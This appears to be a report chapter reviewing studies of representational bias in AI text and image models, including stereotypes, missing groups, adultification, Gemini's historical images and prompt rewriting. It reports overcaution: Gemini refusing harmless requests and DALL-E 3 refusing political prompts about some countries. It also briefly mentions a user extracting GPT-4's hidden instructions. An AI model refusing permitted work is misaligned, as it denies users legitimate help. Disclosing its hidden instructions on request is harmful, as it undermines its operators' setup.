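Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, searched the same 500,000 stories for characters with a stated foreign nationality or ancestry. They found such characters in only 210 of the 250,000 neutral stories, or less than 0.1%. They compare the 14.3% of the US population born abroad with a higher figure, 1.8%, which is the share among only those neutral stories that mention another country.

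Neither percentage can be compared fairly with 14.3%, so that doesn't make the shortage worse than they thought. The requests specified "American" characters, and a 100-word story seldom mentions where anybody was born, so some of the characters named Sarah could be immigrants. A comparison within the stories is more convincing. When neutral stories mentioned another country, they referred to its food, language or a trip there about 55 times as often as to a person from it. In stories requested with one character who helps and one who needs help, only 145 of the helpers had a stated foreign background, and none of those backgrounds was African.

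Evidence on age is older or narrower. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) cites a comparison in which the image generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 all favoured young people and rarely showed women with darker skin. Even material about older people can leave some of them out. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of AI-written teaching cases, describes a study of practice scenarios about older patients. Most scenes took place in a hospital or a doctor's office, and few of the patients were gay, bisexual, transgender or Indigenous. A nursing student who trained on those cases would get little practice with such patients.

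Disabled people are hard to count in generated images because many disabilities aren't visible. Interviews can still show what disabled users notice. In *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, a woman who makes images for social media posts said it bothered her that when she didn't describe a person, the model usually produced a white man. Another participant, who is Black and has diabetes, found that answers about her condition didn't apply to Black people unless she mentioned her race. Both complaints are about race, and the interviews don't establish how often models leave out disabled people.

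### How a shortage becomes near absence

Always choosing the most likely option turns a modest skew in the data into a complete one, as in the nurse example. Van der Linden and colleagues found much the same pattern when models generated profiles of people. For each occupation, the models mostly gave one gender. The racial mix varied more between models, with Gemini spreading its profiles over more groups than the others, but all were more concentrated than the real workforce. Nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic, and Black workers were almost absent from many occupations.

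The researchers distinguish two kinds of distortion, which a company would have to fix differently. They plot each group's share in the models' profiles against its real share, occupation by occupation, and fit a curve. If the whole curve is too low, the model under-represents the group in every occupation. If the curve is too steep, the model exaggerates existing differences, under-representing the group where it is rare and over-representing it where it is common. In the second case, the group's average share across all jobs can still look fair.

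Post-training can also narrow the output. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found the same 11 words in 88.3% of them, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara. These words are uncommon in published fiction and in pre-training data. Hamilton and Mimno traced them to small collections of preference data, where stories of this kind are also a minority. They didn't study demographic groups, but if small datasets can make names like Elias so common in a model's stories, they might also crowd out characters with other kinds of names.

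Users are unlikely to notice that female bears are missing. People made 11.2% of their bears female, and at that rate a parent who read ten bear stories would still have a 30% chance of meeting no female bear. The models made about 0.2% of theirs female, which raises the chance to 98%. In both cases, the parent may read ten pleasant stories and find nothing wrong with any of them. Post-training raters have the same difficulty if they see one or two stories at a time. The difference becomes obvious after a hundred stories, when human writers would almost certainly have produced several female bears.

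### When is absence a harm?

Finkley and colleagues think absence matters even in stories about animals. They draw on the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who argues that visibility helps people see themselves represented and gives their group legitimacy with everyone else. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research showing that people who don't see themselves in a profession are less likely to think they could enter it, and that role models who break a stereotype increase motivation.

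That research is about media in general. None of these audits tested how AI output affects the people who read or see it. *Laissez-Faire Harms* relies on psychology experiments in which words associated with a stereotype made people perform worse on tests. Those experiments are relevant to demeaning portrayals, but they offer little evidence that absence has the same effect. The case of the woman with diabetes is a more direct example of harm, because the answers left out something she needed to know.

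A higher count does not always help, either. Van der Linden and colleagues note that over-representation can also be a distortion. Nguyen and colleagues call the definition of fairness politically contested and decline to propose a numerical one. In the stories they studied, immigrants appeared far more often when the request included somebody who needed help, and few people would consider that increase an improvement.

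An absence probably matters more when the same people see more of a product's output. One story about a male bear is harmless, but a reading app that gives a class of six-year-olds several hundred animal stories a year, with almost no female characters, could plausibly affect what the children expect. Its developer has good reason to count the male and female characters before releasing it.

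## How are people portrayed inappropriately?

Besides counting the characters in a reading app, a tester has to look at what they do, how they look and what assumptions the text contains about them, because the count doesn't show how the app portrays them.

### Forms of inappropriate portrayal

Generative AI can portray people in stereotyped roles or with stereotyped traits. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *He’s tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, gave 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. They report that the men in the stories had plans and ambitions, while the women had emotions, relationships and people to care for.

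A group can also appear mostly in subordinate roles, such as servants, patients or people who need help. In the stories that Nguyen and colleagues studied, for example, many of the immigrants were people who needed help.

Image models sometimes make people look more adult or more sexual than requested. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) asked Meta's image model for pictures of fourteen-year-old girls. Viewers judged the Black girls to be about a year older than the white girls.

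Other output links a group to crime or poverty, as the captions in LAION-400M do for people who look Middle Eastern. Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) reported that in August 2026, Google's AI search tool suggested coffee when a question named a Frenchman and the police when it named an Algerian. A week earlier, Tangermann and Christian's *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (2026) had reported similar answers from the same tool. Saliou's *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (2026) repeated and extended a French comedian's version of the test, and reported racist bias in all three chatbots. A company can easily copy this test because only one word changes between the two questions. But a chatbot's answers vary between tries, so a tester should ask each question many times before attributing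 a difference to nationality.

A model can also reduce a varied group to a single stereotype. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes Liv, an AI character that Meta ran on its social networks. Liv's profile described her as a Black queer mother of two, and she talked about celebrating Juneteenth and Kwanzaa and about her mother's collard greens and fried chicken. Each detail is true of many people, but critics called the combination a caricature. Meta shut its AI profiles down after they went viral in 2025.

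### Women who look younger than men

The largest study of a single stereotype concerns age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (*Nature*). They collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 English words for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". Three people classified every face by gender and into one of seven age groups. When the search didn't mention gender, women were on average 0.37 of an age group younger than men. In Wikipedia's pictures, the gap was 0.71.

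To rule out the possibility that the classifiers had merely underestimated women's ages, the researchers also used pictures of celebrities whose real ages are public. The women were 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia.

Text has the same skew. The researchers measured how strongly GPT-2 Large associates each of the 3,495 words with men or women and with youth or age. The more strongly it associated a word with men, the more strongly it tended to associate that word with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models had similar patterns. The correlation doesn't measure the age gap in years.

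#### Do models only reflect reality?

US census data don't support the stereotype that working women are younger than working men, so a model that repeats it isn't just reflecting the world, as people sometimes argue in defence of stereotyped output. Guilbeault and colleagues found no clear difference between the ages of working women and men from 2009 onwards, and occupations with more women didn't have younger workers. In sales, women were older than men in every census year examined, yet Google's images of sales jobs showed older men and younger women.

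The comparison is rough because the census doesn't give ages by gender for single occupations, so the researchers had to compare whole industries. The defence is also partly right about celebrities, since the women in those photographs were younger. A model trained on the photographs learns a real pattern in who becomes famous and gets photographed, but it may then apply that pattern to people in other occupations, such as accountants.

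The age gap tends to be larger in occupations with higher status and pay, but only weakly. The correlations are 0.08 to 0.11, which account for about 1% of the variation between occupations, so the paper overstates the pattern when it calls the gap "starkest" in these occupations.

#### What the pictures do to people who see them

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested how such images affect viewers, which the audits of missing groups did not do. The images came from Google's search engine, not a generative model. Of the 459 Americans who completed the task, some were randomly assigned to search for pictures of occupations and upload one for each, while the others searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Both groups then estimated the average age of people in 22 occupations.

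Participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave age estimates 5.46 years lower, for the same occupation, than those who had uploaded a picture of a man. But they chose the pictures themselves, and someone who already thinks of florists as young women may well pick a picture of a young woman. The group that searched for apples and guitars is therefore a better comparison. Its members guessed 2.15 years lower for occupations they believed to be mostly female, without having seen pictures of any occupation. Among people who had searched for occupations, the gap between female and male pictures was 0.84 years wider than that, which is probably the best estimate of what the search added. The effect is modest, though it came from one short session.

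The group that saw no pictures of occupations also recommended hiring younger people for jobs it associated with women (correlation 0.58). These participants had this preference before the study, so a model that makes women look young would reinforce a bias that already affects hiring.

### From a portrayal to a hiring score

In the last part of the study, in June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues used ChatGPT, running the small model GPT-4o mini, to write and then rate nearly 40,000 résumés. Most requests included one of 54 occupations and one of 32 names, half of them female. They matched the names for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest.

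ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. It also gave them 0.9 years less relevant experience and graduation dates 1.3 years later. The men were also older when ChatGPT invented the applicants itself, so the pattern didn't depend on the chosen names.

The researchers then had ChatGPT score every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants generally scored higher, and each extra year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's, which adds up to 1.2 points between the ages of 30 and 60. Older men scored highest, but among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

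A difference of about one point out of 100 can matter because the average scores all lay between about 94 and 98. If an employer with 500 applicants interviews only the 20 with the highest scores, one point could easily decide who gets an interview. The portrayal of women as young would then become an allocative harm. This harm could also occur earlier, when an applicant asks a chatbot to draft her résumé and doesn't notice that it has left out or played down some of her experience.

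The experiment doesn't prove that ChatGPT would score a man above an equally qualified woman. ChatGPT rated résumés that it had written separately for each name, so the older men's résumés may have scored higher because they described better careers. To check whether the scoring itself is biased, a tester would have to submit the same résumé under different names. The experiment also involved no real employers, and it used GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model.

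### Stereotypes that many models share

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne et al., 2026) tested 23 more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the researchers work for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. Each prompt asked for a short story in one of ten languages and specified one fact about the main character, such as a religion or a line of work. The models filled in the rest. Three smaller models then extracted the character's age, education, income and other features from the roughly 650,000 stories.

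The team looked for features that appeared unusually often with the specified fact. They measured this with lift, the ratio in the PMI formula before taking the logarithm. If 4% of all characters are Jewish but 10% of those in finance are, the lift is 10 / 4 = 2.5. The team kept the 1,580 associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. They then recruited 247 people in the UK to judge whether each association reinforces a harmful stereotype and whether it is common in reality. About eight people rated each one.

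Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 harmless ones. These are some that the raters considered harmful:

| Fact in the prompt | Feature the models added unusually often | Models, out of 23 | Do raters think it is common in reality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Works in the arts | 23 | Yes |
| Low income | Little education | 23 | Yes |
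| Works in farming | Conservative | 17 | Yes |
| Works in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | No |
| Low income | Immigrant | 6 | Yes |
| Manual worker | Unemployed | 4 | No |
| Woman | Works in administration or support | 3 | Yes |

The last column is relevant to the defence that models only reflect reality. Of the 50 associations with the highest harm ratings, the raters thought that 26 were common in the real world and 18 were not, and they had no clear view on the other six. These are the raters' beliefs rather than measured frequencies, but they suggest that many people consider a portrayal harmful even when they think it is accurate.

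Lift doesn't measure how often users encounter a stereotype. In the example above, 90% of the characters in finance still aren't Jewish. The prompts asked the models to reveal details such as the character's ethnicity, religion and housing, which few users would request, so ordinary stories probably contain fewer of these associations. The raters saw pairs of features without the stories, which may be why they gave the fifth-highest harm rating to the link between living in a city and having no children.

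#### What a company could miss

More capable models did no better. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used test in which models answer questions about people from different groups, but it is one of the 12 models that linked finance with Jewish characters. Models can apparently recognise a stereotype in a question more easily than they can avoid it when writing a story.

Testing only in English would also miss many harmful associations, because roughly half of those a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education. Models linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages connected with developing countries. The count of harmful associations in languages other than English is probably too low, because the raters, who were British and 90% white, may not recognise an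 insult that is obvious in India.

Le Jeune and colleagues also asked the 23 models to rate how harmful the associations were. The models' ratings correlated fairly well with people's (0.62), but they underrated the harm of stereotypes about income, education, age, religion and immigration, and slightly overrated it for gender. A company that uses a model to check its output is therefore most likely to overlook stereotypes about class, which were among the most frequent in the stories.

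Telling the models to avoid stereotypical characters reduced the number of harmful associations, but encouraging them to write diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

### Ten models that disagree about gender

Although the models share these associations, a September 2026 paper is a good reason not to assume that testing one model shows how the others behave. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) gave ten models from nine companies short sentences in the style of a schoolchild, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman figure. They asked each model to imagine the writer's name, age and gender, and repeated each request ten times.

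Their index is the average distance from the stereotyped answer. It is 0 if the model always imagines a girl with the doll and 1 if it always imagines a boy. A non-binary writer counts as 0.5. In a second experiment, the models rated from 1 to 7 whether it would be acceptable to abuse a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse:

| Model | Index, "girls'" sentences | Index, "boys'" sentences | Abusing a woman | Abusing a man |
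|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.065 | 0.275 | 1.48 | 7.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.158 | 0.391 | 4.12 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.311 | 0.013 | 4.87 | 7.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.315 | 0.038 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.158 | 0.198 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.075 | 0.085 | 5.32 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 | 1.04 | 6.10 |
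| Microsoft Copilot | 0.160 | 0.135 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.115 | 0.120 | 4.79 | 5.06 |

Claude Sonnet and Mistral attributed "boys'" sentences, such as one about a Superman figure, to girls more often than they attributed "girls'" sentences, such as one about a doll, to boys. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen did the opposite, and Qwen never attributed a "boys'" sentence to a girl. The other five models showed no significant difference. The result for Claude Sonnet is the least certain because it was not significant without six control sentences that stated the writer's gender.

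A model with "no significant difference" between its scores may still stereotype both girls and boys, because the comparison detects only whether it treats them differently. Grok, for example, gave the stereotyped answer about nine times in ten for both kinds of sentence, so its two scores are nearly equal.

The second experiment's results were more consistent than the paper's title suggests. Six models rated abusing a man as significantly more acceptable than abusing a woman, and Mistral did the same when the question was about torture. No model showed the opposite bias. The remaining three gave the same answer whoever the victim was. Two of them always strongly disagreed, but DeepSeek always answered "strongly agree", which is alarming even though it treats women and men equally.

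Bolzoni and Capraro used one English wording for each task, so another wording might change the results. They also can't explain why the models differ because they don't have access to the training data. Even two models from the same company, Anthropic, differed from each other, so a new version of a model needs its own test.

### AI companions with a stated race

Companion apps let users choose a character to talk to, sometimes including the character's race. To find out whether race changes how such characters behave, Wang and colleagues had three small models play 300 characters that differed in race, gender, income and age. Each character filled in two psychological questionnaires, one about aggression and one about submissiveness. These are the differences in aggression, on a scale from 29 to 145:

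| Comparison | GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian man, compared with white man | −10.3 | +9.2 | Not significant |
| Black man, compared with white man | Not significant | +21.3 | +7.7 |
| Hispanic man, compared with white man | Not significant | +24.6 | +9.5 |
| Indigenous man, compared with white man | Not significant | +32.5 | +10.3 |
| White woman, compared with white man | −12.2 | −3.3 | −7.4 |
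| Lower income, compared with middle income | +13.3 | +13.0 | +7.8 |

Ministral and Qwen reproduced old stereotypes of Black, Hispanic and Indigenous men as aggressive. GPT-5-nano did not, and among men it showed a racial difference only for Asian characters. But it made poorer characters much more aggressive and women much less aggressive. Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have worked specifically on racial stereotypes, which would leave those about class and gender in place. This fits the finding in *StereoTales* that models underrate the harm of stereotypes about income.

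GPT-5-nano's good result on race applies mainly to men. In the same statistical model, the Black women it portrayed scored about 6 points above the white women, and the Indigenous women scored nearly 10 points above them. The evidence for this is weaker, because a joint test of whether race had a different effect on women was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066). A tester who checks race and gender separately could miss a problem that affects only Black women.

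All three models portrayed Asian men as more submissive than white men, by 5 to 12 points on a scale from 16 to 80. Lower-income characters were also more submissive than middle-income characters in every model. They were more aggressive too, although the two traits are close to opposites. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a general assumption of low status.

Ministral's large racial gaps come partly from how it portrays white characters. Averaged over gender, income and age, its white characters scored 76 for aggression, compared with 97 in GPT-5-nano and 94 in Qwen. The three models' scores for Indigenous characters were within 5 points of each other, so you can't tell from the gap between groups alone which group a model portrays unusually.

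Questionnaire answers also may not show how a character behaves in conversation. A character that agrees with "I can't help getting into arguments" may be pleasant to talk to. The researchers interviewed 12 people who use AI companions and let them try a prototype, and the participants disagreed about which portrayals were meaningful and which were stereotyped. Some disliked open references to race but still expected answers that reflected the character's culture. Exaggerating differences between characters produces ones like Liv, but removing every difference would disappoint some users and could make all characters sound like the model's default, which critics say is white.

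### Black girls treated as older than they are

Adultification is the tendency to see Black girls as older, more defiant or more sexually mature than white girls of the same age. Earlier research on people has linked it to harsher punishment at school. Castleman and Korolova looked for adultification in image and language models between November 2024 and April 2025.

In one study, four image models drew Black and white girls aged 10, 14 and 18 in dresses, and 192 paid participants estimated the girls' ages and rated how revealing the clothes were. The results differed by model. At age 18, Playground's Black girls looked 3.5 years older than its white girls, and Meta's looked 2.2 years older. Both models also gave Black girls somewhat more revealing clothes, though Meta's difference was clear only at age 10. FLUX showed no significant difference in apparent age or clothing. Stable Diffusion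 showed none in clothing, but its Black girls looked 1.2 years younger than its white girls at age 10 and 2.5 years older at age 18.

The raters may have had the same bias as the models, since people tend to overestimate Black children's ages. But rater bias can't explain everything, because it should have affected all four models in the same direction. A more serious limitation is that every prompt described the girl's attractiveness, in one case suggestively, so ordinary requests might give different results. The researchers also left Asian and Latina girls out of the image test to save money, so the test can't show whether the pattern is specific to Black girls.

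In the first test of language models, each model was asked directly for ratings from 1 to 5, with questions such as how defiant or mature Black girls are. Every model except GPT-4o rated Black girls higher than white girls on these adultification traits, but most models also rated Black girls higher on traits such as "kind" and "gentle". The average gap was 0.62 points for the adultification traits and 0.43 for the kind ones, so much of the adultification gap may come from a tendency to rate Black girls higher on everything.

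The next test was indirect. Each model had to invent profiles for two misbehaving pupils, with names such as Erin and Latasha, and decide who got detention and who got suspension. The bias score is the share of Black girls suspended minus the share of white girls suspended. It was 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.14 for the largest Llama model and 0.09 for the smaller one, and it was not significant for GPT-3.5. If each pair had one suspension, GPT-4o's score means that it suspended the Black girl 58% of the time.

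When the models had to decide which of two girls had committed an offence, none was significantly more likely to choose the Black girl. Castleman and Korolova suspect that developers have worked harder on bias in criminal matters than in schools. The smaller of the two Llama models blamed Asian girls more often than white girls, while the larger blamed them less often.

GPT-4o gave the most misleading result. When asked directly, it rated Black girls as kinder, less defiant and less mature than white girls, yet it suspended Latasha more often than Erin. A school that relied on those ratings would have had no warning of this.

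## Can correcting one failure cause the other?

If OpenAI had corrected GPT-4o's ratings of Black girls, the correction didn't extend to the model's decisions about suspensions. Worse, a correction can create a new fault. A developer who makes a model show more kinds of people may cause it to include them in scenes where that is inaccurate, and blocking offensive pictures of a group may stop the model from showing the group at all. Google's Gemini chatbot had both kinds of problem in February 2024.

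### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added an image generator to Gemini at the start of that month. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported that users who asked for historical scenes soon received pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and that Gemini apparently refused to draw white people for some users. Gemini also drew America's Founding Fathers as people of colour. Google first responded that generating a wide range of people is "generally a good thing" but that Gemini had got these pictures wrong (AllSides, *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, 2024). *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

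Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the decision on February 23 in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. Google also wanted it to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. But according to Raghavan, the tuning didn't allow for requests that clearly should not show a range, and over time the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

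In the first mistake, a remedy for under-representation produced inappropriate portrayals. Adding Black doctors to a set of pictures that has none corrects a shortage, but putting a Black man in a Nazi uniform shows a member of a group the Nazis persecuted as a persecutor. A racially mixed group of Founding Fathers misleads in another way, because it hides the fact that Black people were excluded from that group.

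A small calculation shows why a rule that suits most requests can fail so badly on these. Suppose a system picks each person's ancestry from five groups with equal probability, and only one group is European. Nobody would object to the resulting dog walkers, but four out of five Vikings would be wrong. The rule needs an exception for history, and somebody has to think of it before release. (The rule is invented. Raghavan's word "tuning" could refer to post-training or to a hidden instruction.)

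### Four places to step in

Rebalancing training data changes what a model learns, but it only balances the attributes the developer counts. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of male surgeons and 100 of female surgeons, and 60 of the women are smiling at the camera instead of operating. If the developer includes each woman's photograph ten times, the numbers of men and women are equal, but the training set now has 600 pictures of smiling women. Equal numbers in the data don't guarantee equal numbers in the output either, since Stable Diffusion generated a far smaller proportion of female engineers than its training images contained. A company that builds on another developer's model also can't rebalance the data that model was trained on.

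Post-training is cheaper, and it can change who appears. After post-training, OLMo 3 wrote about many more women but kept its stereotypes about which jobs they do. The effect also depends on the range of the training examples. If they reward variety and none involves a historical scene, the model is likely to vary the demographics of Vikings in the same way as those of dog walkers.

Developers can use hidden instructions to change a user's request without changing the model. The instructions may be part of the system prompt, or a second model may rewrite the user's words before the image generator receives them. Developers can add or remove these instructions quickly, which makes them attractive after a scandal. But the image generator keeps its existing associations, and anyone who uses it without the instructions will see them in its output.

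Filters are applied last, and they can block a demeaning picture but can't supply the one that should have been there. Their mistakes can also make a group or a country harder to depict. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger et al., 2026) reports this problem in OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which refused 72% of prompts about politics for China, 66% for Taiwan and 50% for Russia, compared with under 17% for English-speaking countries. OpenAI may have had good reasons to be careful with political images, but the refusals made it much harder to illustrate an article about a Taiwanese election than one about an Australian election. OpenAI's newer GPT-Image refused fewer requests and spread its refusals more evenly, and Google's Imagen refused none.

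### Rewriting the user's words

OpenAI has used hidden changes of this kind since at least July 2022, when it announced one for DALL-E 2 that applied to requests for people of unspecified race or gender. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the practice, reports that in December 2023 Derek Leben got GPT-4 to reveal its instructions for writing image descriptions. GPT-4 was to specify each person's gender and ancestry, and to assign ancestries with "EQUAL probability". A month later, the instructions no longer included this rule.

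Something similar was still happening in DALL-E 3 in January 2025. When Urman and colleagues asked for "a family", the system rewrote the request to describe a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black teenage girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. Such families exist, but if a system chose each member's ancestry independently from five groups, only one in 625 pictures of a family of five would show members who all share one. A Nigerian or Korean user who wanted a family like their own would almost never get it without asking. A developer that aims for variety within every picture, rather than across many pictures, can make families with a shared ancestry almost disappear.

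OpenAI's developer documentation still describes automatic prompt rewriting, according to Popular AI, and OpenAI's interface returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt". People who use such products through a website usually can't see the rewritten prompt or turn rewriting off. xAI also rewrites prompts, but around March 2026 it stopped returning the rewritten versions, so Urman and colleagues had to leave xAI out of their study.

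Rewriting prompts has a legitimate purpose, because a three-word request leaves an image generator a lot to fill in, but it can get in the way of people who know what they want. Popular AI cites an experiment with 1,891 participants, some of whom had to reproduce a given picture by prompting. Automatic rewriting cut DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 on this task by 58%. That figure measures general control over the picture and doesn't isolate changes to people's race or gender.

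### The WORLDVIEW test

Earlier audits looked only at finished pictures, so they couldn't show whether a stereotype came from the image generator or from the rewriting of the prompt. Urman and colleagues built a set of prompts called WORLDVIEW to separate the two. It covers 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room", divided equally among 14 areas of life, including housing, politics and policing. Each subject appears once in English with no place named and in 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. The team ran them through DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and saved the rewritten prompts and the pictures.

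These are a few of the rewrites:

| Request | System | Some of what the rewriting added |
|---|---|---|
| An opposition politician in Australia | DALL-E 3 | The Sydney Opera House and a koala |
| A person doing sports in Egypt | DALL-E 3 | The Nile, with pyramids in the background |
| A lawyer in Finland | GPT-Image | Snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag motif |
| A person dressed for a party in Morocco | Imagen | A gold-embroidered kaftan in a lavish courtyard house |

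The team first measured how far naming a place changed the rewritten text. Using cosine similarity, as Girrbach and colleagues did with CLIP, they compared the version for a place with the version for no place at all:

markedness = 1 − cosine similarity of the two rewritten prompts

A score of 0 means the two texts match in meaning. The United States had the lowest score in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African places were also near the top. A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Cairo probably should differ from one in Ohio, but the order of the scores suggests that the systems' default living room is American.

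The second measure, flattening, is closer to stereotyping. It averages two shares. The first is the share of the words added for a place that are distinctive to it, and the second is the share of the 280 prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. For Swiss and Nordic places, only 15% to 22% of the added words were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. For example, shares of 20% and 90% give a score of (0.20 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.55, the score GPT-Image received for Finland in Swedish. So the rewriting added snow, pine trees or birches to Finnish scenes about advertising and politics as well as holidays.

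The flattening doesn't divide simply between the West and everywhere else. Switzerland and Finland were flattened more than China or Ukraine, whose distinctive words mostly appeared where they were relevant. A koala beside an Australian politician is silly, while a desert and traditional robes in every kind of Saudi scene repeat a picture of Arabs that has done them harm, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. To do that, the team read through the distinctive words, and found pharaohs and sphinxes for Egypt and sombreros, cactuses and mariachi bands for Mexico.

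#### The same image model with two prompts

An image generator might draw pyramids for Egypt regardless of how the prompt was rewritten. To test this, Urman and colleagues gave both the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to two open image models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They kept all other settings the same and used only four English-speaking countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. Another AI model then described the images, and the team compared the words in its descriptions.

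Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia only with the rewritten prompts, as did pubs and cobblestones for the United Kingdom and marigolds for India. In each image model, 13 to 15 words like these became significantly more common with the rewritten prompts, and only one or two became rarer. Most of the words that were distinctive only with the original prompts had nothing to do with culture. India was a partial exception, because the image models drew bindis, dhotis and curry even with the original prompts.

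Since only the prompt changed, this is strong evidence that rewriting causes some of the stereotypes, but weaker evidence of how many. In the commercial systems, on average only 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in the picture descriptions were also among the most distinctive words in the rewritten prompts. The team also used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, to do GPT-Image's rewriting, and a larger one might add better details. The pictures' flattening scores rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in Flux, but these increases are hard to interpret. The scores were high to begin with because they count any distinctive word, including those unrelated to culture.

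Prompting in a language other than English also changes the images. *SoS* (2026), another study of image models, reports that even the least affected model put saris in more than 16% of its pictures when prompted in Hindi. Urman and colleagues therefore ran a test on Switzerland, comparing prompts in German, French and Italian with English prompts and rewritten English prompts. The rewriting added lederhosen and fondue beyond the changes caused by language. No comparable test exists for Egypt, Mexico or Saudi Arabia.

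The reason the companies' rewriting models add these things isn't public. They may do so because people complained for years that image generators made every place look American, and a pyramid is an easy way to make a picture look Egyptian. If so, the stereotype, like Gemini's historical pictures, is a by-product of an attempt at inclusion. Fixing only the image generator would not remove the pyramids, because a generator that follows instructions well will draw whatever the rewritten prompt describes.

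### Google's quick fix in August 2026

The Gemini episode that the French press covered in August 2026 involved text rather than pictures, and this time Google had corrected too little. In the comedian's video, the AI summary above Google's search results advised a woman alone with an Italian man to enjoy his charm while trusting her intuition. Saliou writes that when the man was Algerian, the summary gave the police phone number in its second sentence.

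Google admitted on X that the results "aren't what they should be". It added that the results varied a lot between searches and that the warnings were not unique to any one group, according to Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*. By August 26, the same searches returned generic answers or a request for more context, Euronews reported. A search about being alone with a Muslim reportedly returned an answer calling this "completely normal, safe".

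Google hasn't explained what it changed, but it made the fix within days, so it probably added an instruction or a filter rather than retraining the model. If so, the model would still associate Algerians with danger, and the association might appear when a user phrases the question differently. The assurance about Muslims could also be a small failure. If a search about an Italian produces remarks about charm and one about a Muslim produces a statement that they are safe, the product still presents Muslims as people who might be dangerous. A tester should compare the corrected answers across groups as carefully as the original ones.

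### What should a default picture show?

Behind the arguments about Gemini are four views of what an image generator should do when a request leaves somebody's race or gender open.

One possible standard is that an image generator's pictures should match the real population. This gives testers a figure to check and avoids the charge of social engineering. Choosing the population is difficult, because a product with users in Lagos and Oslo has no single one to match. According to Popular AI, OpenAI acknowledged in March 2025 that its demographic choices might not suit particular places or cultures. Matching today's workforce also repeats any injustice that shaped it, as Engelmann and Susser objected.

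Raghavan defended variety by default. No single picture of a person walking a dog is the correct one, so a range serves more users. But people who make pictures for a living complain about having to undo choices they never asked for. Popular AI describes a developer who requested a child named Kate making pizza with friends, received five children of five different ancestries, and asked whether the system could leave ethnicity unspecified. A text can do that, but a realistic picture has to show somebody, and if the developer doesn't specify an ethnicity, it is in effect determined by the training data.

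Following the historical record resolves how to depict Vikings, but not a dog walker. Even for historical scenes, the rule needs exceptions, because a theatre company may want a Black George Washington for its poster. The fourth view, which is to follow the user, supports granting that request, and Google and OpenAI both accept this view for explicit requests. But it isn't sufficient on its own, because most people don't specify race or gender, and some ask for demeaning pictures on purpose.

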